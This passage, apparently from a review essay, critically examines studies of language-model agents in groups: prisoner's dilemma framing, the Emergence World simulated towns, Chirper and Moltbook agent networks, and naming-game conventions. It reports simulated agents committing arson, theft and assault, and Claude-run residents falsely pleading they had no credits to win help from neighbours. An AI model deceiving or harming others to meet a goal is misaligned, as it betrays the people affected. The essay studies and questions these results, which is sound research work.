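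A steady cooperation rate may even mean that a model is not responding to the game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told five small open models either that they had one fixed partner or that their partner would keep changing. People cooperate less with changing partners (28.5 per cent) than with a fixed one (56.1 per cent). Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, but cooperating always meant answering "B", the first option listed, so it may only have been repeating a letter.

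The layout of a persona shouldn't matter to a player choosing between payoffs, but GPT-5.2 responds to it reliably. The 95 per cent interval for the 75-point change runs from 62 to 88 points, so someone who knows the layout can predict the model's play quite well. To count as a disposition to cooperate after prose and defect after bullets, the response should carry over to other settings, and the evidence for that is poor. Ye and colleagues also compared bulleted and prose personas in a simulated social network, where they measured how far agents interacted with others who shared their views. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had shifted most in the prisoner's dilemma, barely changed on this measure (0.002), while GPT-5.2 shifted by 0.194. The effect of layout seems to depend on the combination of model and task, so it is better to treat it as a prompt artefact when assessing claims that a model is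 cooperative.

Willis and colleagues found a response to framing that held across games. Given a collective instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote less cooperative strategies than Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini in all three games they tested. In the public goods game, its typical strategy was close to cooperating only if all three other players had cooperated in the previous round, while the other two models' strategies were closer to requiring only one. Its selfish strategies cooperated more than the other models' until the final round and then slightly less, which resembles the pattern Affonso found in other Gemini models with a different method. Gemini seems to have its own way of interpreting an instruction to serve the group or itself, which a single cooperation rate would have hidden.

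## Simulated towns and agent-only social networks

Agents in a simulated town live together for days, remember what their neighbours did to them, and choose from a long list of actions instead of the two that most of those games offer at a time. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by Emergence AI, a company that builds systems of AI agents, describes five such towns from spring 2026. The residents of one town, all run by Grok, committed 183 crimes and were dead within about four days. The residents of another, all run by Claude, committed no crimes and passed dozens of laws.

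### Ten residents, fifteen days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on the same experiment, reports that every town had the same ten residents, with the same names and roles, such as Anchor, a conflict mediator, and Flora, a resource strategist. Each town had more than 40 places to visit and used real-world weather and news. The residents acted through more than 120 tools, commands that the program carries out, such as writing a blog post, hugging a neighbour or setting fire to a building.

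Residents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost a credit. Everyone started with three credits and could earn more by presenting recent achievements to their neighbours, who awarded grants by vote. Residents could also propose laws, which passed with 70 per cent support.

Four towns ran on a single model each. In the fifth, Claude ran two residents, GPT-5-mini two, Grok three and Gemini three.

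| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | No votes |

The crime counts are from the company's post, and most of the voting figures are from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Akkil and colleagues define the voting percentages as shares of individual votes, though Gizmodo treats them as shares of proposals passed. The mixed town's count of 352 crimes is uncertain. The paper's breakdown by resident adds up to 237, and a language model that classified every logged action flagged 600 violations there, though it also counted lies, failed attempts and mere mentions of a crime.

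Some of the contrasts in the table are weaker than they look. Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, and both averaged about 46 crimes a day. Claude's 98 per cent approval rate is partly due to the voting procedure. A proposer's support counted automatically, so a proposal passed as soon as six others had voted for it. Residents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or about 5.7 each, which suggests that voting often ended before the last few residents had taken part, so any dissent among them would not have been recorded.

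The residents of Grok's town appear to have died from lack of energy, not crime, according to an analysis of the published logs in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). Some had stopped recharging while they still held credits. GPT-5-mini's residents also all died, though they committed only two crimes in total, while Gemini's residents committed the most crimes and all survived. Survival in these towns seems to depend more on recharging than on avoiding crime.

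### What the prompt asked for

Akkil and colleagues held the roles, rules and tools constant, so they attribute the differences between towns to the models. Every town also shared the same prompt, which can't by itself explain why they differed. But the prompt both encouraged and prohibited violence, which can explain why they differed in violence in particular.

The system prompt gave each resident a need called Influence and listed ways to replenish it. A resident could write a good blog post, get a law passed, or "assert social dominance" by punching or intimidating someone. According to the next sentence, physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description labeled arson an extreme crime, to be used only if the character "is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like a stage direction. Anchor's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", with legislation, public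 posts and physical confrontations as suggested methods.

A resident that punched a neighbour was therefore following one instruction and breaking another. The towns compared how each model dealt with this contradiction, and the models do seem to differ. On the first day, Anchor proposed a law in Claude's town requiring public research claims to be testable, while in Grok's town a resident called Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back. The role allowed both responses. Grok may be more inclined to violence than Claude, or it may play an assigned character more literally, and we can't tell which from the towns.

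The prompts also differed slightly, because each one named the model that powered the resident. Models are trained on a lot of text about one another, and Grok has a reputation for having few restraints, so a resident told it was Grok could have acted to fit that reputation. Running Grok's town again with Claude's name in the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

The comparison was also between particular versions of the models. Grok, Gemini and GPT ran in fast or small versions, and Grok's did not use step-by-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet, however, is not Anthropic's smallest model. Akkil and colleagues say they chose the models for cost and don't intend to rank developers.

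Claude's town had no recorded crimes, but some of its residents deceived their neighbours, which a count of crimes alone would miss. Residents often told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would soon shut down. Akkil and colleagues checked these pleas against residents' recorded balances and confirmed 18 false ones in Claude's town, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. A plea sent to five neighbours counts as five, so the 18 probably represent only a handful of episodes. Claude's residents also had more time to beg than Grok's.

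### Ten residents are not ten observations

Each town had ten residents, but they shared one history. In Grok's town, retaliation, threats and a theft followed within 90 minutes of Blackbox's first punch, and those events entered the memories of the residents involved. Without that punch, several of the later crimes might not have happened.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information such a group contains. If any two residents of the same town have a correlation of $\rho$ in their behaviour, then $n$ residents are worth

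$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten residents and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. With a correlation of 0.2 it is still only 3.6. The thousands of actions in a town's log help even less, because each resident's actions also depend on its own earlier ones.

Simulating more towns would strengthen the evidence far more than adding residents. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and state that the overall character of each town stayed the same while the numbers varied. They report one representative run of each and say they therefore make no statistical claims. Their other conclusions also need evidence from more towns. For example, they argue that outcomes cluster into a few distinct types, but they describe five towns and give each one a different label.

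Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that crime counts can vary widely between runs of the same simulated town. The original program isn't public, so they rebuilt the town from the released prompts, role descriptions and logs. Their version had 39 tools, lasted two or three days, and used a newer Grok model because the original had been retired. Three runs that differed only by chance produced 33, 4 and 0 crimes. In a later version, where residents could report crimes and have the offender punished, five runs under the same rules produced 123, 89, 33, 13 and 2 crimes.

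One of these Grok runs was therefore as crime-free as the published Claude run. This doesn't overturn the original result, because the rebuilt runs were shorter and two of those first three towns collapsed for lack of energy. But one town per model isn't enough to rank the models when results for the same model under the same rules can differ sixtyfold.

The rebuilt town is poor evidence that Grok is violent, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted it until it resembled the original. In the later versions they rewarded crime, choosing the smallest reward that produced at least ten crimes a day. The town is better evidence about the effect of roles. With that reward in place, one resident, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes (90 per cent). All ten residents ran on the same model, so the difference between Anchor and the other nine must come from their roles and what happened to them.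 Anchor stood out in every version of the rebuilt town, which makes the role a much more likely cause.

Role alone doesn't explain the agents' conduct either. In the original mixed town, the Gemini agent playing Anchor committed only three crimes, while two other Gemini residents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 in the paper's breakdown. Conduct seems to depend on the combination of model, role and history, and none of these experiments varied all three separately.

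Both teams have a commercial or professional interest in finding disorder in their simulated towns. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the system of enforced rules that they tested in their town, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. Gizmodo points out that Emergence AI offers the "formally verified safety architectures" that it recommends.

### The same model in different company

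Akkil and colleagues also found that a model's conduct depends on its neighbours, an effect they call normative drift. In the town where every resident ran on Grok, 4.6 per cent of actions were crimes, but only 0.4 per cent of the Grok residents' actions in the mixed town were. Claude's residents committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed town. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

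One resident, Kade, committed all three of Claude's crimes, all against Flora, who had been burning buildings since day 4. By day 10 she had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened her once and stole from her twice.

Kade committed three crimes in 4,122 actions in the mixed town and none in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. At the mixed-town rate, it would be expected to commit 1.3 crimes in the all-Claude town, and the chance of seeing none would be about 26 per cent. This calculation treats each action as independent, but the three crimes came in a single burst, so the real chance is higher.

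Even if the change is real, "drift" may be the wrong word for it. Nobody in the all-Claude town burned down Kade's home, so we don't know how Kade would have responded there. Kade may have followed the same rule in both towns, retaliating only when attacked, like a prisoner's dilemma player that copies its opponent's last move. That explains its behaviour at least as well as learning bad habits does, particularly as it attacked only the resident who had attacked it. If Kade had absorbed the other town's norms, it should eventually have robbed a bystander.

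Kade's role complicates the case further, because Kade was a risk researcher instructed to take the risks that other agents avoid. Lovely, the other Claude resident of the same town, whose role was to build a community, committed no crimes. On day 12 she published a statistical analysis of the residents' aggression, with four predictions to score later.

The tenfold drop in Grok's crime rate is larger and harder to dismiss, but the comparison is flawed. The 4.6 per cent figure averages all ten roles in Grok's own town. In the mixed town, Grok played only the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist, while Gemini played Anchor, Flora and Mira. Some of the drop may come from Grok no longer playing the more combative roles. A fairer test would use the published logs to compare Grok's three residents with the same three in its own town.

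Akkil and colleagues suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained Grok. Elsewhere they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority" and praise the Claude pair for keeping up their research there. The first description is right by headcount, because eight of the ten residents committed fewer than ten crimes each. But if a peaceful majority restrains its neighbours, it is odd that this one had so little effect on Flora and Mira.

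The paper raises the possibility that crime in the mixed town levelled off because the residents had begun to restrain themselves. A simpler explanation is that few residents were left to commit crimes. According to the company's post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten died.

Deception changed in the opposite direction from crime. Claude's residents lied about their credits in their own town, but the audit confirmed no lies by either Claude resident in the mixed town. Living with other models may have made Claude both more aggressive and more honest, or both changes may be chance, since each comes from one run.

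The Kade episode depended on a long run, since a ten-minute test would not include ten days of arson. A developer would want to know that Claude retaliates in such conditions. But by day 10, Kade's memories, its neighbours and the state of the town had changed, and so had its prompt, because residents could write convictions into a section called the soul. To find the cause of the retaliation, researchers could save the town on the morning of day 10 and restart it many times, sometimes with the fires removed from Kade's memory and sometimes with Claude playing Flora. The Werewolf replays used the same method on single days.

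### Who follows whom on Chirper

Chirper.ai is a social network like X where every account belongs to a language-model agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) covers 32,000 of its agents and 7 million posts over a year, a much larger sample than the simulated towns provide.

The study looks for homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. It turns each post into a list of 384 numbers that represents the post's meaning, then averages the lists for each agent. Agents that write about similar things have similar averages. The study then divides the network into communities based on who follows whom, and measures how closely each agent resembles the others in its community. Agents in the same community did resemble one another.

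Agents that follow each other may be alike because language models prefer their own kind, as ChatGPT and GLM seemed to on the dating show. They may also have started out different and grown alike by reading each other's posts, a possibility raised in the study. Comparing their posts from before and after one followed the other can help separate preference from influence.

A third possibility, which timing can't rule out, is that agents resemble each other because their users described them similarly. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which draws on the same site, explains that human users create the agents by writing a short description of their identity, interests and personality. If two users each describe a chess enthusiast, both agents will post about chess and probably follow accounts that do the same, as a chess enthusiast would. Their similarity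 comes from the users' descriptions and existed before either agent read the other's posts. The site also ran its agents on a changing pool of models, so it is hard to attribute a network-wide pattern to any one model.

In *PNAS Nexus*, Marios Papachristou and Yuan Yuan reported asking language models to choose whom to connect with in made-up and real networks. The models tended to choose partners who already had many connections, shared a contact with them, or resembled them. They favoured similar partners in friendship networks but leaned towards dissimilar ones in workplace networks.

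This makes it unlikely that the models have a general preference for similar company. Their answers seem to reflect how people befriend their peers and look elsewhere in an organisation for advancement. That is a stable rule of a kind, but researchers have documented these human patterns for decades, so a model could reproduce them from its training text. On Chirper, the format imitates a friendly social network and people write the personalities, so one would expect homophily whether or not the models have any preference.

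### Who is posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, attracted a lot of attention in early 2026 because the agents appeared to discuss philosophy and their own consciousness without human involvement. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as the largest public society made up only of agents, with over two million registered.

The number of registered agents is a poor measure of activity. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives totals from February of 2.45 million registered agents and 775,620 posts. Even if every post came from a different agent, more than two-thirds of the agents had never posted. Of the posts the study collected, 58 per cent were automated spam for minting digital tokens. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every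 three and a half minutes around the clock. Its researchers did not check whether every account was run by an agent.

People can steer an agent on Moltbook by telling it what to post on a particular occasion, or by writing the files that define it and then leaving it alone. Most agents there run on OpenClaw, the program behind NetMind's dating show. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the main text files that set out such an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, and store its memory between sessions. The study concludes that the agent resembles a programmable persona more than an independent actor.

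*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to detect the first kind of steering from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post at a fairly steady rhythm, while a person who steps in will disturb it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average:

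$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{sd(gaps)}}{\text{mean(gaps)}}$$

Suppose one agent posts after gaps of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.35, so its score is 0.09. Another agent's gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 15.6 hours, because its owner had it post several times one evening. The average is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6.7 and the score is 1.7. The study treats agents that score below 0.5 as autonomous and those that score above 1.0 as influenced by people.

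The study sorted 226,938 posts into 158 topics. Posts by the human-influenced authors were concentrated in promotion and spam, and some topics contained only their posts. Posts by the autonomous authors were spread more evenly over technical, philosophical and social subjects. So the philosophical talk was not simply dictated by owners, although many observers had suspected it was.

However, the score can misclassify accounts. An agent that posts at random times has an expected score of 1.0, the threshold for human influence, even if no person is involved. An agent that posts whenever it finds something interesting could score similarly. A person who schedules advertisements with a timer would score close to zero and be classed as autonomous. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people partly steer 15 to 20 per cent of active posters,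 but neither this method nor the score can show what an owner typed.

More importantly, timing can't detect the second kind of steering. If an owner writes that the agent is fascinated by consciousness, it may post about consciousness every four hours for a month and earn a perfect score for autonomy. Even the decision to post may come from the owner, so an agent that starts an argument unprompted may be following instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a file of rules that instructs an agent nicknamed Maverick to start conversations, take positions and not wait for human input, with the line "Better to engage than stay silent."

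### Conversation or imitation

*The Moltbook Illusion* also measured how often agents commented on each other's posts. It counted 68,207 links, each from one agent to another whose post it had commented on. Only 371 pairs of agents were linked in both directions, and their links made up 1.09 per cent of the total. The study puts the share in typical human social networks at 20 to 30 per cent. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that the network has some large-scale features of human ones, such as short chains of contacts between any two members, but raises the question of whether the posting is social at all or "largely an as-if performance".

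Low reciprocity is evidence that these agents don't form friendships, but weaker evidence that they couldn't. An agent that wakes every few hours, reads the newest posts and comments on one will seldom meet the same author twice, and if its files don't record who commented on its own posts, it cannot reciprocate. The comparison with humans also favours humans, because strangers who comment on a busy forum reciprocate less than friends do. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* calls the lack of a matching human sample the most important gap in its evidence.

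OpenClaw agents can edit their own files, so the longer they run, the harder it is to tell whose preferences they express. After a month, an agent's personality file may contain its owner's words, its own additions and phrases from other agents. If its interests have changed by then, the cause could be the model, contact with other agents or an edit by its owner, and its public posts would look the same in each case.

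Researchers can avoid part of this problem by releasing their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* does this, varying the personality, model and rules of the agents it places on Moltbook. One of its rule files forbids an agent from keeping any memory between sessions, so the agent can't drift. Comparing this agent with one that keeps its memory but is otherwise identical would show how much of a change over time depends on accumulated history. Experimenters still don't control the other two million accounts, and two agents with identical files will encounter different ones.

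## Group conventions: formed by interaction or recalled from training

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested whether groups of language models can form a convention, an arbitrary pattern such as shaking hands that people follow because others do. They ran every agent themselves and let the agents exchange only single letters, which makes a group habit easier to trace. They concluded that the models can form conventions. Two critics objected that the models may have been trained on descriptions of such experiments and reproduced the known result.

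### The naming game

The experiment used the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. The program repeatedly draws two agents at random from a group of 24, and each picks a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.

An agent's prompt lists at most its last five meetings, with both players' letters and the points. It describes a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", without mentioning that the partner keeps changing or that a group exists. The program shuffles the list of letters every time. The model gives its letter before its reason, so the wording of the reason can't influence the choice. All the agents in a group are copies of one model. They earn points for matching their current partner, not for agreement across the group.

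### Four agents and two letters

Suppose there are four agents and two letters, Q and M. In the first round, the program pairs Ann with Bob and Cat with Dan. Ann and Bob both happen to pick Q, while Cat and Dan both pick M, so all four succeed. The program then pairs Ann with Cat and Bob with Dan. Each agent repeats the letter that worked, so both pairs fail.

If all four keep repeating their first success, the group will stay split two against two. It will also stay split if every agent switches after a failure, because Ann then moves to M while Cat moves to Q. The group can agree only if, after a failure, one partner sometimes switches while the other doesn't. The winning letter therefore depends on which agents switch more easily.

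Ashery and colleagues measured this for Llama 3.1 70B. An agent that had succeeded with Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 93.6 per cent of the time, while an agent that had succeeded with M and then met a partner playing Q switched to Q only 84.1 per cent of the time. If our four agents follow these rates independently, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least three of them will play M in the third round, and a 9 per cent chance that at least three will play Q. Otherwise they remain split two against two. M has the advantage even though the agents had no measurable preference for it at the start.

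### What the groups did

With ten letters to choose from, groups running on each of the four models settled on one letter. Groups on three of the models did so within 15 rounds of play across the group, and those on the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did groups that could use the whole alphabet.

We learn little about language models from convergence alone, because a well-mixed group of short programs would also reach agreement if each played whichever letter its recent partners had used most. It is more surprising that some letters won far more often than others, since the letters are interchangeable and the textbook naming game gives each the same chance.

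Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and examined it in groups that could choose only Q or M. The table shows how often a model with an empty memory chose M, how many of 40 groups settled on M, and how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention. A committed agent plays the rival letter whatever its partners do.

| Model | First choice is M | Groups settling on M | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
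|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 agents | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None needed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50 per cent. Llama 3 picked M slightly less often than Q at first, yet its groups settled on M every time, so they can't simply have amplified a small initial preference. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time, and overturning either of Claude's conventions took the same number of committed agents. These are all old models, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

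The bias also varies with the labels. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance. Ashery and colleagues also rewrote the prompt as a narrative and as a bulleted list, and replaced the letters with random strings. A biased consensus appeared each time. This suggests that the bias doesn't depend on one wording, but it doesn't show that the same label wins under every wording.

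### The charge of data leakage

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. The first concerns the team's code. In the textbook naming game, each agent keeps a list of words, and when two agents match on a word, both delete every other word on their lists. Barrie and Törnberg found this rule in the code and argued that it makes convergence trivial, because a word that has succeeded once is mechanically more likely to succeed again.

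Their second objection is that the models may have learned the game in training. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 answered that this was a coordination game, that a player should repeat a successful choice, and that play would lock in to a single action. Most of the other models also identified the game and the best move, but were worse at predicting the convergence.

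If so, the same transcripts could come from agents adapting to one another or from each agent acting out what it has read about players in coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, since a model could still recognise its structure. They would find a completely new game more convincing, but researchers would then need to know how people behave in it. They also point out that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students, who have studied such games, are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

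### Does the deletion rule matter?

The team replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) that the deletion rule is a standard part of the naming game and operates only within a pair. The rule can't explain how pairs that have settled on different words later come to agree, which is the problem Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan faced.

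The rule probably never applied to the language models, which is a simpler answer to the objection. Barrie and Törnberg cite a file that, according to the code description on the *AI-norms* page, belongs to the program for the theoretical model, which the team ran for comparison. The published results fit this reading, because they include Llama agents that succeeded in their second meeting and still had the failed first one in memory. A deletion rule would have removed the losing letter. The reply confuses matters by defending the rule as if the experiment had used it, but the objection seems to fail either way.

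Models' answers can affect the outcome even when the deletion rule is explicit. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the program shows a model its list and a word, and deletes the other words only if the model says the word is on the list. Models sometimes say no when the word is on the list, so nothing is deleted. They also sometimes say yes when it isn't, and the program then replaces the whole list with a word the agent had never used.

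### What recognition can and cannot explain

The reply to the second objection begins with a test by Flint Ashery and colleagues, who asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced a single player or a whole population. The answer was always a single player. When GPT-4.1 predicted "global" convergence, it was referring to two partners settling on one action. Most published work on the naming game involves large populations, so the team argues that the models weren't drawing on that literature.

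This is only modest evidence, because the prompt mentions one opponent and the answers mainly show that the models read it correctly. A model could still apply what it has learned about two-player coordination without connecting the game to research on populations. Barrie and Törnberg's test has a similar weakness, because a model that names a theory when asked for one may not have used that theory during play.

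They also tested only half of the strategy, by asking for the best move after a success. The Llama 3.1 agents did repeat a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time, but as the four-agent example shows, a group can't reach agreement by repeating successes. Agreement depends on how agents respond to failure, which the test didn't ask about.

The team's strongest argument is that recognising the game gives a model no basis for choosing one letter over the other. The payoffs are the same for Q and M, and it's hard to imagine a text that recommends M. A model that reproduced the published result would have given both letters an equal chance, but the Llama 3 and 3.1 groups chose M in all 80 runs. This preference may well ultimately come from training, since everything a model does depends on its training. But data leakage means repeating a known result, and these groups departed from it.

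The committed minorities are weaker evidence than the reply suggests. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that a model following a memorised script would keep using the established letter, so a minority could never overturn it. That rules out a fixed script but not a flexible rule such as "play what your partners have been playing", which a model could easily have learned from texts on coordination. The tipping points could also be remembered, because earlier research on people had reported that a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. The sizes of the minorities are better evidence against recall of that finding. They ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the letter, and a model repeating the human result should have stayed closer to 25.

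Llama 3.1 provides a clearer case. Even when every agent remembered only successful meetings with Q, the group moved to M without any committed agents. This contradicts the advice the models produce when prompted, which is to repeat a success. After two successes, agents switched from Q to M 1.1 per cent of the time but from M to Q only 0.1 per cent of the time, which may explain the group's move.

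The critics are right that convergence alone does not show how a group learned to coordinate. The group would converge whether it had learned from its training text or during play, and nothing in these experiments distinguishes the two. The team also accepts that leakage can spoil other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. When the team informally tried this game in early 2024, most models attributed their choices to the existing literature.

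### From six agents to ten thousand

The same group, with one more colleague, then studied the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They used eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, but an agent with two words to choose from and a memory of five meetings can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers gave each model every possible memory once, recorded the probability that it would choose each word, and had simulated agents choose words according to those probabilities.

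In the preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked the method for one model and one pair of words by running the model 1,000 times on each of 64 shorter memories. The results differed significantly from the table in four of the 64 cases, and chance alone would produce about three.

In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen, create or reverse the models' initial preferences. For example, models that already leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on it even more often, and models that were neutral between "White" and "African" settled more often on "African". Llama and GPT-4o both initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but their groups more often settled on "gay". For Llama, this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more.

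The words were only labels for two equivalent moves, so these results don't imply that the groups had views about Mexicans or gay people. Flint and colleagues explain that "misalignment" here means a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values.

The convention a group settled on also depended on the model. When the options were "her" and "his", all four models started with nearly the same preferences, yet Phi and QwQ groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". If the models were recalling one published result, their groups should have settled on the same word.

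The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. Luck averages out as groups get larger, so even a slight advantage wins in a large enough group. In a simplified calculation where each agent independently plays the stronger word with probability 0.55, that word has a majority in about 69 per cent of groups of 25, 84 per cent of groups of 101 and 99.9 per cent of groups of 1,001. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents for one pair of words in Llama to about 10,000 for another in QwQ.

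For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. If $s_k$ is the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$, that share changes at the rate

$$\sum_{i,j} s_i s_j\, T_{ij \to k} \; - \; s_k$$

The sum adds up all the meetings that put an agent into state $k$, where $T_{ij \to k}$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ enters that state after meeting one with memory $j$. The last term subtracts agents whose memory changes when they play. The equation has no random element, so a group that starts with empty memories always reaches the same outcome. In many cases, agreement on the weaker word would also be stable if the group could reach it, but a large group that starts with empty memories never does. However, large Llama groups often failed to agree at all on "old" or "young", and on "less" or "more".

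*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), an independent study of norms in language models, questions whether a word is a convention if a large group of one model always chooses it. A convention is supposed to be arbitrary, meaning that the group could have settled on something else. The study adds that the original experiment was not designed to show where the models' norms come from.

### Is the bias in the model or in the group?

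In the later study, all the group results come from a table that the researchers built by questioning one model at a time. A model's choices with an empty memory don't predict the group's choice, but its choices with each possible memory, together with the rules for pairing agents, do. Ariel Flint Ashery, the lead author of the first experiment, said of language models that "what they do together can't be reduced to what they do alone" (City St George's, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*), which is hard to accept without qualification given the later results.

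The collective bias therefore depends on both the model and the group. Each model responds consistently when particular words succeed or fail, at least under this prompt, and that is close to a disposition. Interaction within the group produces the histories that bring it out, so a developer who tested the model only at the start of a game would miss it.

Some later experiments may have this blind spot. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed 16 agents in fixed networks, where each could play only with its neighbours. To check that the models didn't favour particular letters, it examined 2,000 first choices made without memory. Llama 3 would have passed a test like this with the letters Q and M, then chosen M in every group.

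### When agents can see the majority

In the naming game, an agent learns about the group only through its partners. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) instead repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's opinion, and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents kept no memories and received no reward for agreeing.

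Let $m$ be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first was nearly always close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

Here $h$ is the model's own leaning and $\beta$ is its tendency to follow the majority. With invented values of $h = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If nine in ten of the others hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only 6 per cent of the time. A large group that starts nine to one against the first opinion will therefore settle with about 96 per cent holding the second, even though each agent would be more likely to choose the first in an evenly divided group.

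De Marzo and colleagues observed groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B. When a group started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", it consistently moved towards self-identification. When nine in ten agents started with biological sex classification, virtually every run ended there. But the same model always chose renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting point, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always ended with gender self-identification.

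A temporary minority or majority of stubborn agents could also have a lasting effect on a group's opinion. After 35 stubborn supporters of biological sex classification joined the 50 Gemma agents and later left, the group kept the new opinion. But on the topic of energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

A group's consensus is therefore poor evidence of what its members prefer. An observer who saw only the end of a Gemma run couldn't tell whether the consensus reflected the model's own leaning or the starting point. The tendency to conform may come from the models themselves, but listing everyone else's opinion in the prompt before requesting the model's own may also encourage agreement.

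### Measuring emergence

Few studies of groups measure as much as these do. La Malfa and colleagues draw on more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 to criticise work on emergence, and only a few of those papers define a clear way to measure it. The behaviour reported in the others might be only what a capable model would have done on its own.

They suggest borrowing a distinction between weak emergence, which one can derive from the parts and their rules, and strong emergence, which requires new laws or assumptions. The collective bias is weakly emergent by this standard, because Flint and colleagues could calculate it from a single model's responses. The bias is still real, and being able to calculate it means we understand it better.

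La Malfa and colleagues also present the opposing view, that researchers first have to observe emergence. Biologists described flocks of birds and economists described market crashes as patterns that nobody had programmed or predicted. This is a fair defence of exploratory work, but such observations can't show whether interaction caused the pattern. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) proposes studying how a model's trained tendencies combine with its social situation, which is roughly what the table of memories made possible in the naming game.

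The naming-game studies have the advantage of defining agreement in advance (in the later study, as matches in at least 98 per cent of recent meetings) and comparing the group with a single agent. Researchers could add a similar comparison to a simulated town, even one with several models, by editing the neighbours' actions recorded in a resident's saved prompt and giving that prompt to a fresh copy of the resident's model.

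## An audit of 576 simulations and five reruns

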